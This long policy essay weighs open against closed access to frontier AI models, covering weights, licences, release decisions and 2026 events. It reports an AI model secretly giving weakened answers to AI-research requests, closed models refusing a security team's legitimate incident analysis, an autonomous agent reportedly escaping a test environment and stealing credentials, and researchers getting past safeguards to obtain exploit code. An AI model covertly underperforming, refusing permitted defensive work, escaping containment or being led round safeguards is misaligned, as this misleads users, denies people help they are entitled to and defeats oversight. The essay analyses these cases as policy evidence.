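# Open and Closed Access to Frontier AI Models: Should They Converge?

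## What open and closed access mean

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) give others access to their models in two main ways. A closed model stays on the developer's computers, and people use it through an app or by sending it requests over the internet. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, are mostly closed, and the best open-weight models follow some months behind. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether this division should last. Some want developers to open the strongest models, some want those models to stay closed, and others want convergence, in which open and closed developers would move towards similar levels of access and disclosure.

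### Weights, APIs and safeguards

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them. During training, the developer's computers gradually adjust the weights over a huge body of text until the model predicts text well and, after more training, follows instructions. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as the learned parameters that turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. The files are large but portable. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and Meta reports in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model fits in the memory of two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes each.

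An application programming interface (API) lets other people's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. A bank's customer-service program, for instance, can send the model a customer's question and receive an answer without the bank having a copy of the model's weights.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. It takes far less computing power than the original training. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts, and someone else might fine-tune the same model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

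Refusals of that kind are one of several safeguards against misuse. A developer can train the model to turn down certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor use to ban abusive accounts. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this layering as defence-in-depth, because another measure may still work if one fails. It also found that sophisticated attackers who had ten attempts got past safeguards about half of the time. Only the trained refusals are in the model's weights. The filters, monitoring and bans are part of the service around the model, so a downloaded copy comes without them.

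### Six levels of access

The view of openness as a spectrum owes much to Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts a large public library of models. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) placed release decisions from 2018 to 2022 on a six-step scale: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. The more open a release is, the more easily outsiders can audit and study the model, and the harder it is for the developer to control the risks. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the fully open Olmo models, still used this gradient in *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture in October 2026.

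A slightly different set of access levels is more useful for today's language models. Staged release is a schedule for moving through several levels rather than a level itself. Vetted access, limited to approved users, and fine-tuning through an API each change what outsiders can do enough to count as separate levels.

| Level | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
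| Unreleased | Read whatever the developer publishes | Everything |
| Vetted users only | Use the model, if approved | Choose users, monitor, patch, withdraw |
| Public app or API | Use the model and test its answers | Monitor, patch, withdraw |
| API with fine-tuning | Also modify behaviour, within set limits | Monitor, screen training examples, patch, withdraw |
| Downloadable weights | Use, inspect, modify and keep running | Publish newer versions |
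| Full open source | Also study the training and rebuild the model | Publish newer versions |

At the unreleased end, outsiders may not even know that a model exists. Solaiman gives Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher as examples of systems that were announced but fully closed. Only the developers' staff could research them, and the developers could cherry-pick the samples they published.

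Vetted access lets a developer block risky uses and revoke permission later. Solaiman notes that approved users can still share passwords or screens, so unapproved people may gain access even when the model never leaves the server. That risk is much greater when the developer hands over the model's weights, so sending them to a few trusted users is closer to a public release than it seems. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted launch.

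A public app allows people to type requests and read answers. An API also lets researchers send thousands of test questions by program and measure the results. These tests sometimes reveal details the developer has not published. For example, EleutherAI, a research collective, used its testing software to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered through its API. But API users see only the model's outputs. The developer can log their requests, limit how many they send, and replace the model with a new version. If it retires the old version, outsiders can no longer use it or repeat experiments on it.

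When a developer offers fine-tuning through its API, customers upload examples and the developer trains a separate version of the model on them. Customers can use this version but never receive its weights. The developer can check the examples for signs of misuse, refuse the job, or shut the modified version down.

Most of these powers end once the weights are public. People can run the model on their own machines, inspect the internal calculations behind an answer, and train it further on data they do not want to share. They can also pay another company to host it. Meta, for example, made Muse Spark Open available on release day through the APIs of Together AI, Groq and several other hosts. A model offered through an API can therefore still be open-weight. Its users can change hosts or do without one, instead of depending on the developer and its chosen partners as they would with a closed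 model.

Developers modify open-weight models on a large scale. They have built more than 170,000 models on Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey.

The OECD's *AI openness* warns that developers effectively lose control over how a model is used after release and that users can circumvent safeguards. A developer can publish a corrected version, but each holder of the old one decides whether to switch. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed monitoring and other duties on developers after release. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, argues that no developer of an open-weight frontier model could have met these duties, because nobody can patch or police copies already in circulation.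 Meta responded to this loss of control by giving Muse Spark Open additional safety training before release, which strengthens the only safeguard distributed with the weights.

Full open source also lets researchers study how training shaped the model. *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), from the Open Source Initiative, describes a study of Olmo, a model from the non-profit institute Ai2. Researchers inserted new facts into the training data and tracked when the model memorised or forgot them. The weights alone would not have been enough for this, because the researchers needed the full dataset and saved copies of the model from different stages of training. Others can in principle rebuild such a model, but doing so takes as much computing power as the original training.

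These levels also differ in whether a developer can reverse its choice. It can open a closed model at any time, but it can't undo an open release, so a company that later decides against openness can apply that decision only to future models.

### Access, transparency and licence

In public debate, people often conflate three things: who can access a model, how much its developer has disclosed about it, and what users may legally do with it.

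Transparency concerns what a developer discloses. The OECD separates a model into code, documentation and data (which includes the weights), each of which a developer can open or restrict to a different degree. Nobel and colleagues distinguish eight components, including computing power, the hidden instructions a company gives its model, and the people who do the work. They criticise US policy documents for focusing almost entirely on the weights, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for equating "open source" with "open weight".

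Access to a model is different from transparency about it. A closed developer can publish a long system card, which reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards, while an open-weight developer can disclose almost nothing about its training data. Researchers therefore measure disclosure separately. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, scores developers on what they publish. Downloading a model lets outsiders test it more deeply, but they cannot tell from the weights which books it was trained on or which safety tests the developer skipped.

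A licence sets the legal terms for using a model. Lambert sorts the licences of open-weight models into permissive and custom ones. Permissive licences such as MIT, which DeepSeek uses, and Apache 2.0, which covers OpenAI's gpt-oss, let people use, change and sell the model as long as they keep a notice. Custom licences add conditions. Companies that sell access to Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, or to Muse Spark Open need a separate agreement above a threshold of $20 million. Llama's licence required developers to put "Llama" in the names of derived models, and Google's terms for its first three generations of Gemma models allowed it to restrict use remotely. Courts have tested few of these conditions. Even a developer with a firm legal right to stop someone from using a model gives up the technical ability to do so when it releases the weights.

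"Open source" is the one term here with a formal definition. The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in 2024. It carries over four freedoms from the free-software movement: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To give users these freedoms in practice, a developer must release three things on suitable legal terms:

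- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the system;
- enough information about the data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

The third item caused the most argument because it does not require developers to release all their training data. According to the Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, developers must share whatever data they legally can, give the source of data that others can view or buy, and describe in detail any data that has to stay private, such as patient records. Critics hold that without all the data nobody can fully reproduce or check a system. The Initiative replies that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and shut it out of fields like medicine. The critics are right that a model can satisfy the definition and still be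 impossible to reproduce exactly. Even so, few models satisfy it. When volunteers tested the definition, Olmo and EleutherAI's Pythia passed, and Meta's Llama 2 and xAI's Grok did not. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the required account of its data. The definition may change, since the Initiative has begun a series of public meetings on its future, described in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

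Almost everything that newspapers and companies call open-source AI is thus open-weight, and the dispute over frontier models is mostly a dispute about weights.

### Release decisions from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI set the early precedent for holding a language model back. In 2019 it released four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months, from smallest to largest, and used the time to research possible harms with outside partners. In 2020 it released GPT-3 only through an API. Solaiman's timeline shows that limited and closed releases became more common after GPT-2, especially for large models from large companies.

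OpenAI was less transparent about GPT-4, released in March 2023, than about GPT-3, although access to the two models was much the same. OpenAI had described GPT-3's design in some detail. In its GPT-4 technical report, it published test scores but withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and training method, citing competition and safety.

Meta took the opposite approach, releasing the first LLaMA in February 2023, Llama 2 that July and the much larger Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued publicly for what he called open source. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that put pressure on American developers of closed models. Late that month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that his company might have been "on the wrong side of history" on openness. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released the weights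 of gpt-oss, which the OECD called a significant shift for a company that had championed the closed approach.

By then Meta was growing more cautious. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it opened. On 8 April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model, promising open models later, as Ars Technica reported in *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). The public could use it in Meta's app, but only selected users got an early version of the API. The Decoder, in *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, noted that it was the company's first model without open weights. Meta released its first paid API with the next version, Muse Spark 1.1. *Meta Sparks A Price War* treats that release as a change in Meta's identity from open alternative to low-cost closed competitor.

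Meta's new identity lasted only months. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough to run on a laptop, and Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay against leaving powerful AI to a handful of companies. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), Zuckerberg presented open American models as the answer to Chinese ones, and Meta pledged to open Muse Spark 1.2. Meta released it as Muse Spark Open on 15 October. PyTorch announced fine-tuning tools for it the same day in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026).

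But the return was partial. Three days earlier, in *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta had introduced what it called its most capable models, which it offered only through its API and its coding product. The model Meta opened is less capable than the ones it sells as a service.

Several other large developers also have both open and closed models. OpenAI keeps its main GPT models closed but has published gpt-oss. Google keeps Gemini closed and publishes the smaller Gemma models. Anthropic is the clearest example of a closed developer, since its Claude models are available only as a service. The developers best known for open weights are the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. In the United States, the chip company Nvidia and the start-ups Thinking Machines Lab and Arcee AI have released large open-weight models. But most American open models with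 over 100 billion parameters from the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer survey. Fully open-source models still come from institutes and public projects such as Ai2, EleutherAI and a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers.

Open and closed models also differ in capability. According to Mozilla, the four highest-scoring models on a widely used index of AI performance on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open, with the open models roughly four months behind.

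### What would converge

Since "open" and "closed" each cover several arrangements, a call for convergence can refer to at least three different things.

One way for open and closed access to converge is through the release of weights. Closed developers could release more of them, perhaps for older or smaller models as Meta and OpenAI have done, or open developers could start to hold back their strongest models. Some licences have already become more permissive and others more restrictive. Google moved Gemma from its own restrictive terms to Apache 2.0 with the fourth generation. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in June 2026, but in August it attached a condition to GLM-5.3 that requires companies above a $10 billion threshold to go through a security review.

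Another is research access. A closed developer could let vetted outsiders fine-tune a model, examine its internal workings or test it without some of its safeguards, while keeping the weights on its own servers. Open-weight developers already let everyone do most of this. They could also release the training code and data, which researchers need to answer some questions about a model's origins.

The last is published information about what went into a model, how the developer tested it, and what went wrong. Both kinds of developer could disclose more without changing who holds the weights. Competition could also make them converge by leading each to publish as little as the other.

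Convergence therefore raises three separate questions, one each about weights, research access and published information. In each case, should closed developers share more, open developers share less, or both?

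## The case for opening the strongest models

Advocates of open access want closed developers to release more weights, including those of their strongest models. Their main concern is dependence, because a hospital or software company that builds its work around a closed model needs continued permission from whoever runs it, and only a few companies run the strongest models.

### Premises and conclusion

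Ben Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center who previously led public policy at Stability AI, set out the argument in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). It has four premises:

1. Frontier models may become a critical technology, as the companies that build them predict.
2. If the strongest models stay closed, everyone who needs them will depend on a few firms and will be unable to inspect, adapt or control what they use.
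3. Governments should restrict a general-purpose technology only on confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less costly measures cannot reduce.
4. The evidence that open models pose such a risk is weak.

Brooks concludes that governments should permit and promote open release by default, including for frontier models. Brooks calls the alternative "digital feudalism", in which small businesses and public agencies have to automate their work with tools rented from a few companies.

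Brooks's argument depends mainly on the demand for confident evidence. Brooks divides risk into three parts: how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and how confident anyone can be in those estimates. A speculative forecast of catastrophe therefore counts for less than a well-documented harm of the same expected size. Brooks also points to defences outside the model. Banks can block suspicious payments, software companies can fix vulnerabilities, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons.

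Brooks objects to making developers liable for what others do with modified copies, as California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have done, because open developers would have no clear way to comply. But Brooks accepts restrictions on software built for unlawful use and, if necessary, would require frontier developers to obtain outside tests before a release, share the findings with government institutes and record the reasons for their decision. Brooks's argument supports letting Meta publish the weights of its strongest models, but a government would need some further reason to make OpenAI or Anthropic do the same.

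The claim that the evidence of danger is weak has become outdated faster than the other arguments for openness. Brooks wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Less than a year later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that the company's Mythos 5 model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anyone making Brooks's argument today has to show that opening such a model would add little danger, or that dependence is bad enough to justify the risk.

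### Supporters and their interests

Some supporters care mainly about people's control over the tools they use. In *Openness in AI development*, written for the digital-rights group Access Now, Giandana Gigena (2026) describes projects that use openness to increase people's agency over AI, and calls openness a path to long-term independence. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a December 2026 essay in the Journal of Democracy, argues that activists need open-weight models to fight authoritarianism.

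Others worry about national dependence. *The Open Dividend* (2025), a report by the British think tank Demos, argues that the UK must embrace openness to thrive in AI. Mozilla, which supported the report, applied the same reasoning in *Open by Design* (2025) to other countries that cannot outspend the United States or China but can collaborate.

Elizabeth Seger, who directs digital policy at Demos, has taken a more qualified view. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) credited open release with enabling outside scrutiny, speeding up progress and spreading control over AI. But they concluded that some highly capable models would be too risky to open, at least at first, because attackers could disable the safeguards and flaws in a model are harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software. They recommended pursuing the same benefits in other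 ways, such as giving researchers and auditors special access. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, also rejects openness at all costs, and proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete with the large companies.

Several prominent supporters stand to make money from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so it gains when more organisations run their own. On 24 July 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted a link to an open letter whose signatories warned Washington against over-restricting open-source software. The 35 corporate signatories included Microsoft, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Mozilla also signed, according to *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026), by its chief technology officer. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) compares using a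 closed model to renting and using an open one to owning. It is by Hrant Kostanyan of Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models.

Closed developers have the opposite interest. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused the leading ones of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

### What users would gain

A buyer can examine an open model closely before relying on it. With the weights, auditors can look for hidden failures, such as a coding model that inserts security holes, and can repeat one another's tests on an identical copy. Kostanyan complains that closed developers design their own tests, grade them and publish results that most outsiders cannot reproduce. Seger and colleagues doubt that publishing the weights is enough, since finding a model's flaws takes much time and money. Giving auditors special access to closed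 models could achieve much of the same, but a small company would then have to trust someone else's inspection.

Open weights also let people adapt a model to local needs. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 38,000 variants of models from the French company Mistral and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, according to Brooks. Mozilla gives examples from places with little commercial appeal. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. In East Africa, farmers can get a diagnosis by pointing a phone at a cassava leaf, even without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. These are good reasons to have open models, but weaker reasons to open the strongest ones, which are too large to run on a phone.

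Privacy improves when an organisation runs a model on its own machines, because its prompts and documents never reach the developer. A closed developer can promise confidentiality, but the customer has to trust the promise. Safeguards sometimes require the developer to keep more data. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and acknowledges that the policy had a downside with customers.

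A downloaded model also stays the same until its owner changes it, which matters to people whose work depends on a particular version. Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, told SC Media that newer models increasingly refuse to analyse attack code, and has stayed with Claude Opus 4.6 for that reason. But Opus 4.6 is closed, so Krell can use it only as long as Anthropic offers it.

The remaining benefit is price competition, and its value depends on how concentrated the market is. Kostanyan cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers account for about 88% of US enterprises' API use in working products. According to Mozilla, however, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's data exclude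 companies that buy directly from a developer, and Menlo's cover only US enterprises. Krikorian estimates that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but 4% of the revenue.

Open models are cheaper. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model on 1 September 2026 scored three points below the leading closed model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, at 60% of the price. Its score differed from Fable 5's by two points, at 30% of the price. Some companies have switched to open models to save money. *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, written by Frank and published by the Wilson Center, describes how Lindy, which makes an AI assistant, moved from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to DeepSeek V4 Flash. It also reports that some companies have started to ration their use of closed models after very large bills.

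Mozilla calculates that the price of the cheapest model at GPT-4's level fell about sixtyfold in 45 months, but it does not separate the effect of competition from open models from that of better chips, more efficient models and competition among closed developers. Open models a few months behind the frontier already put pressure on prices, so opening the strongest models would mainly add competition for the tasks that only they can do.

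### Hidden limits on AI research

In the summer of 2026 the fear of losing access became much less hypothetical. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted users. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. These openly passed requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model, but acted secretly on requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models.

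In a paragraph of the 319-page system card, Anthropic wrote that it would limit the model's effectiveness on such requests and that this would be "not visible to the user". A researcher could receive a deliberately weakened answer and think it was the model's best. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). According to Futurism, the company wanted to stop the model from being used to improve itself, and had published a report days earlier on how self-improving AI could escape human control.

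Researchers were furious within hours. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called the loss of access "appalling" and the policy anti-science. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He argued that the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that "secret sabotage" supported the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

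The next day Anthropic apologised and dropped the secrecy, but kept the limits. The company told Fortune (2026) that it would now visibly send flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and give API users a reason. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

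Making the limits visible addressed the deception but not Howard's objection, because Anthropic still decided who could use its best model for AI research. Releasing the weights would have removed that power, but it would also have given everyone, including the least careful developers, the help that Anthropic was trying to restrict.

### The June suspension

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department that restricted access much further. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department issued the order under export controls, the rules that restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad.

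The order left Americans free to use both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both for everyone while keeping its other models available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) described the order as unprecedented, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

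Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code, including Kimi K2.7 from the open-weight developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If it is right, the government suspended a model used by hundreds of millions of people over a capability that other available models also had.

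Opinions on the order varied. Ball, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would ban the British from using American models. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process with clear technical grounds.

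Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, more than 100 according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but stops harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

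The suspension lasted less than three weeks, but it showed that customers can lose access to a model even if they choose a trustworthy developer. Anthropic wanted to keep serving its customers and had been able to do so only hours earlier. If the model had been open-weight, the government could have stopped new downloads from American sites, but not the use of copies already abroad. Advocates of openness see this as a protection that their opponents consider a loss of control.

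### The government chooses users

During the same weeks, the White House gained a say in who received new models. An executive order of 2 June allowed AI companies to work with the government to choose "trusted partners" for early access to the strongest models, according to The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that later that month the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages. In early July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was blocking allied countries from the most powerful models.

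In mid-July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the latest models, citing two people familiar with the matter. One said that future releases would need explicit government approval of the partners involved. The White House would give that approval through Gold Eagle, a new programme for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the members of their own vetted-access programmes, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

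A White House official denied that the government approves releases and told CNBC that companies decide their timing and scope. The June order shows that the government could override those decisions when it wanted to, but it does not confirm what CNBC's sources said about Gold Eagle. Outsiders have little way to check, because the administration decided not to publish the voluntary testing framework it agreed with developers in August or the list of trusted partners, according to Fortune (2026).

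Brooks's warning about concentration was mainly about a few companies controlling AI. But if a government also chooses who can use the models, a foreign university or a small firm may be refused a model that its developer is willing to sell, and may never learn why.

### The Hugging Face breach

Closed models can also fail their users without anyone deciding to exclude them. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems and stole credentials over a weekend. The company's security team wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions and work out what the agent had done.

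According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried to analyze the incident log with closed models through their APIs. This meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, Zhipu's open-weight model, on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the credentials in the log never left the company.

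Later in July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Opus and Fable were the models that had refused much of the work. The attacker turned out to be a combination of models from OpenAI, including one it had not yet released. According to Kostanyan, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment.

*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that open models let the team work "without asking anyone's permission". Delangue's business is built around open models. Sacks cited the case as proof that American safeguards had harmed defenders. In its own, more restrained disclosure, Hugging Face said the experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

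Kostanyan also overstates slightly by writing that Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2 "to deter the attack". The team used it to reconstruct the attack. The incident is still good evidence that defenders benefit from a capable open model, but it is weaker evidence for opening the strongest models, since GLM-5.2 was good enough. Vetted access for security teams might also have solved the problem, but only for teams approved before the emergency.

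### Hardware, hosts and future releases

A model's weights are of little use to someone who cannot run them. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. When Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed about 1,400 developers, the most common challenge was infrastructure or computing costs, named by 27%. Developers also put open models into production less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points.

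*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) also argues that what worked for open-source software may not work for frontier models, because training, running and maintaining one costs far more than maintaining ordinary code.

Many users therefore rent open models from a hosting company and lose some of the benefits. The host receives their prompts, and it can raise its prices or drop the model. Users can switch hosts if they object to one company's decisions, but switching protects them less from a government's decisions. SiliconANGLE reported that in 2025 the US Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to a trade blacklist, which could have cut off companies without a licence.

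Developers can also stop releasing their weights. Brooks concedes that frontier models may become so expensive that only firms with other profitable businesses will give them away, and perhaps only for a time. Meta's retreat and partial return show how quickly such a policy can change. Developers can raise prices quickly too. On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their old level, the first list-price rise for an open model in Mozilla's records. Other hosts can undercut such an increase because they have the same weights. But only the developer can release its next model, and a permanent copy of the current one loses value as the frontier advances.

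*Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) argues that downloading a model does not give an organisation the expertise to steer it or to replace the things it depends on. Since most leading open models are Chinese, a European agency that adopts one may exchange dependence on American companies for dependence on Chinese ones, though it would keep a working copy if relations broke down.

Opening the models may also leave large companies in charge of everything around them. Scott (2026) argues in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that the industry's rival letters on the subject lead to the same future. Krikorian accepts part of this criticism, arguing that power is moving from the model to the software around it, which determines what an application can access, remember and do, and that large developers are keeping that software closed. Krikorian advises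 developers to store their data in portable formats and to keep an open model ready even if they rely mainly on a closed one. Anyone who had done this before 12 June could have switched to the open model that evening, if it was good enough for the job.

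## The case for keeping the strongest models closed

Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 within hours in June 2026 because nobody outside the company had the weights. For its customers this was a weakness of closed models, but people who want the strongest models to stay closed see it as an important protection. They make four separate arguments, each with its own assumptions:

1. Nobody can take back published weights, so a developer that is unsure how dangerous a model is should keep it closed. This assumes that the developer will learn something by waiting and that nobody steals the weights in the meantime.
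2. Monitoring, filters and bans work only while the developer runs the model. This matters if they stop a good share of misuse, and if the people they stop have no equally good model to turn to.
3. While closed models lead, defenders can prepare for what open models will soon be able to do. For this to work, defenders must get access early and fix what they find before the lead runs out.
4. Revenue from closed models pays for the next ones. This assumes that open models could not attract enough money, and that rapid progress at the frontier is desirable.

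A developer can accept all four arguments and decide not to publish its own best model, so none of them requires a law against open weights.

### Amodei and Huang

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends closed frontier models but does not want to prohibit open ones. In July 2026, after reports that US officials might stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, he wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights (Amodei, 2026). He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression. He wrote that whether the weights are open is irrelevant to that danger.

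Amodei wants export controls on chips, action against distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and mandatory safety testing rather than a ban on open-weight models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*. Mandatory testing could still block some open releases. If a regulator tested models after training away their refusals, as an attacker might, an open-weight developer could fail where a closed developer with the same model would pass, because the closed developer also has filters and monitoring.

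Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known opponent of Amodei's position. The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that he considers open-weight models essential for the economy to adopt AI safely and securely. He and other technology executives warned that restrictions could weaken cybersecurity and concentrate power in a few closed providers. The same week, Fortune (2026) quoted him calling the latest Chinese models "excellent" and saying they "should be used". Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign the open letter Huang promoted. Hsiao (2026), in *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI*, mentioned a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for tighter controls.

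In a report published in late September, Anthropic called Zhipu's GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

Both sides say they want to help defenders. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Fortune it was very important to put AI tools in defenders' hands. Huang would help them by letting everyone download capable models, while OpenAI and Anthropic give their most capable cybersecurity models to approved users first. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who should get a new capability first and who should decide.

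### Releases that nobody can undo

When Meta announced its first LLaMA model on 24 February 2023, it tried to limit access to approved researchers and officials. By 3 March, someone had leaked the weights to the public. Meta at first fought to remove the copies, but in July it published the weights of Llama 2 (Björkegren 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*).

Irreversibility matters most when a developer has misjudged its model, as OpenAI has admitted doing. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Brockman wrote in August 2026 that the company had underestimated how good they were at real cyberattacks, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. OpenAI said it was strengthening its safety requirements in response. If it had published the models' weights based on its earlier assessment, the stricter requirements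 would have come too late to apply to them.

Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model will prove dangerous. If it waits six months before publishing the weights, users lose six months of the benefits of openness. If it publishes at once and the model is dangerous, the harm may continue for years. Waiting makes sense if the developer can use those months to find out whether the model is dangerous.

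This is a good reason to delay a release, but a poor reason to keep a model closed forever. Once a model has been in wide use for a year or two, its developer has learned most of what it will learn about the dangers, so waiting longer has little value.

### Monitoring, filters and Anthropic's release pause

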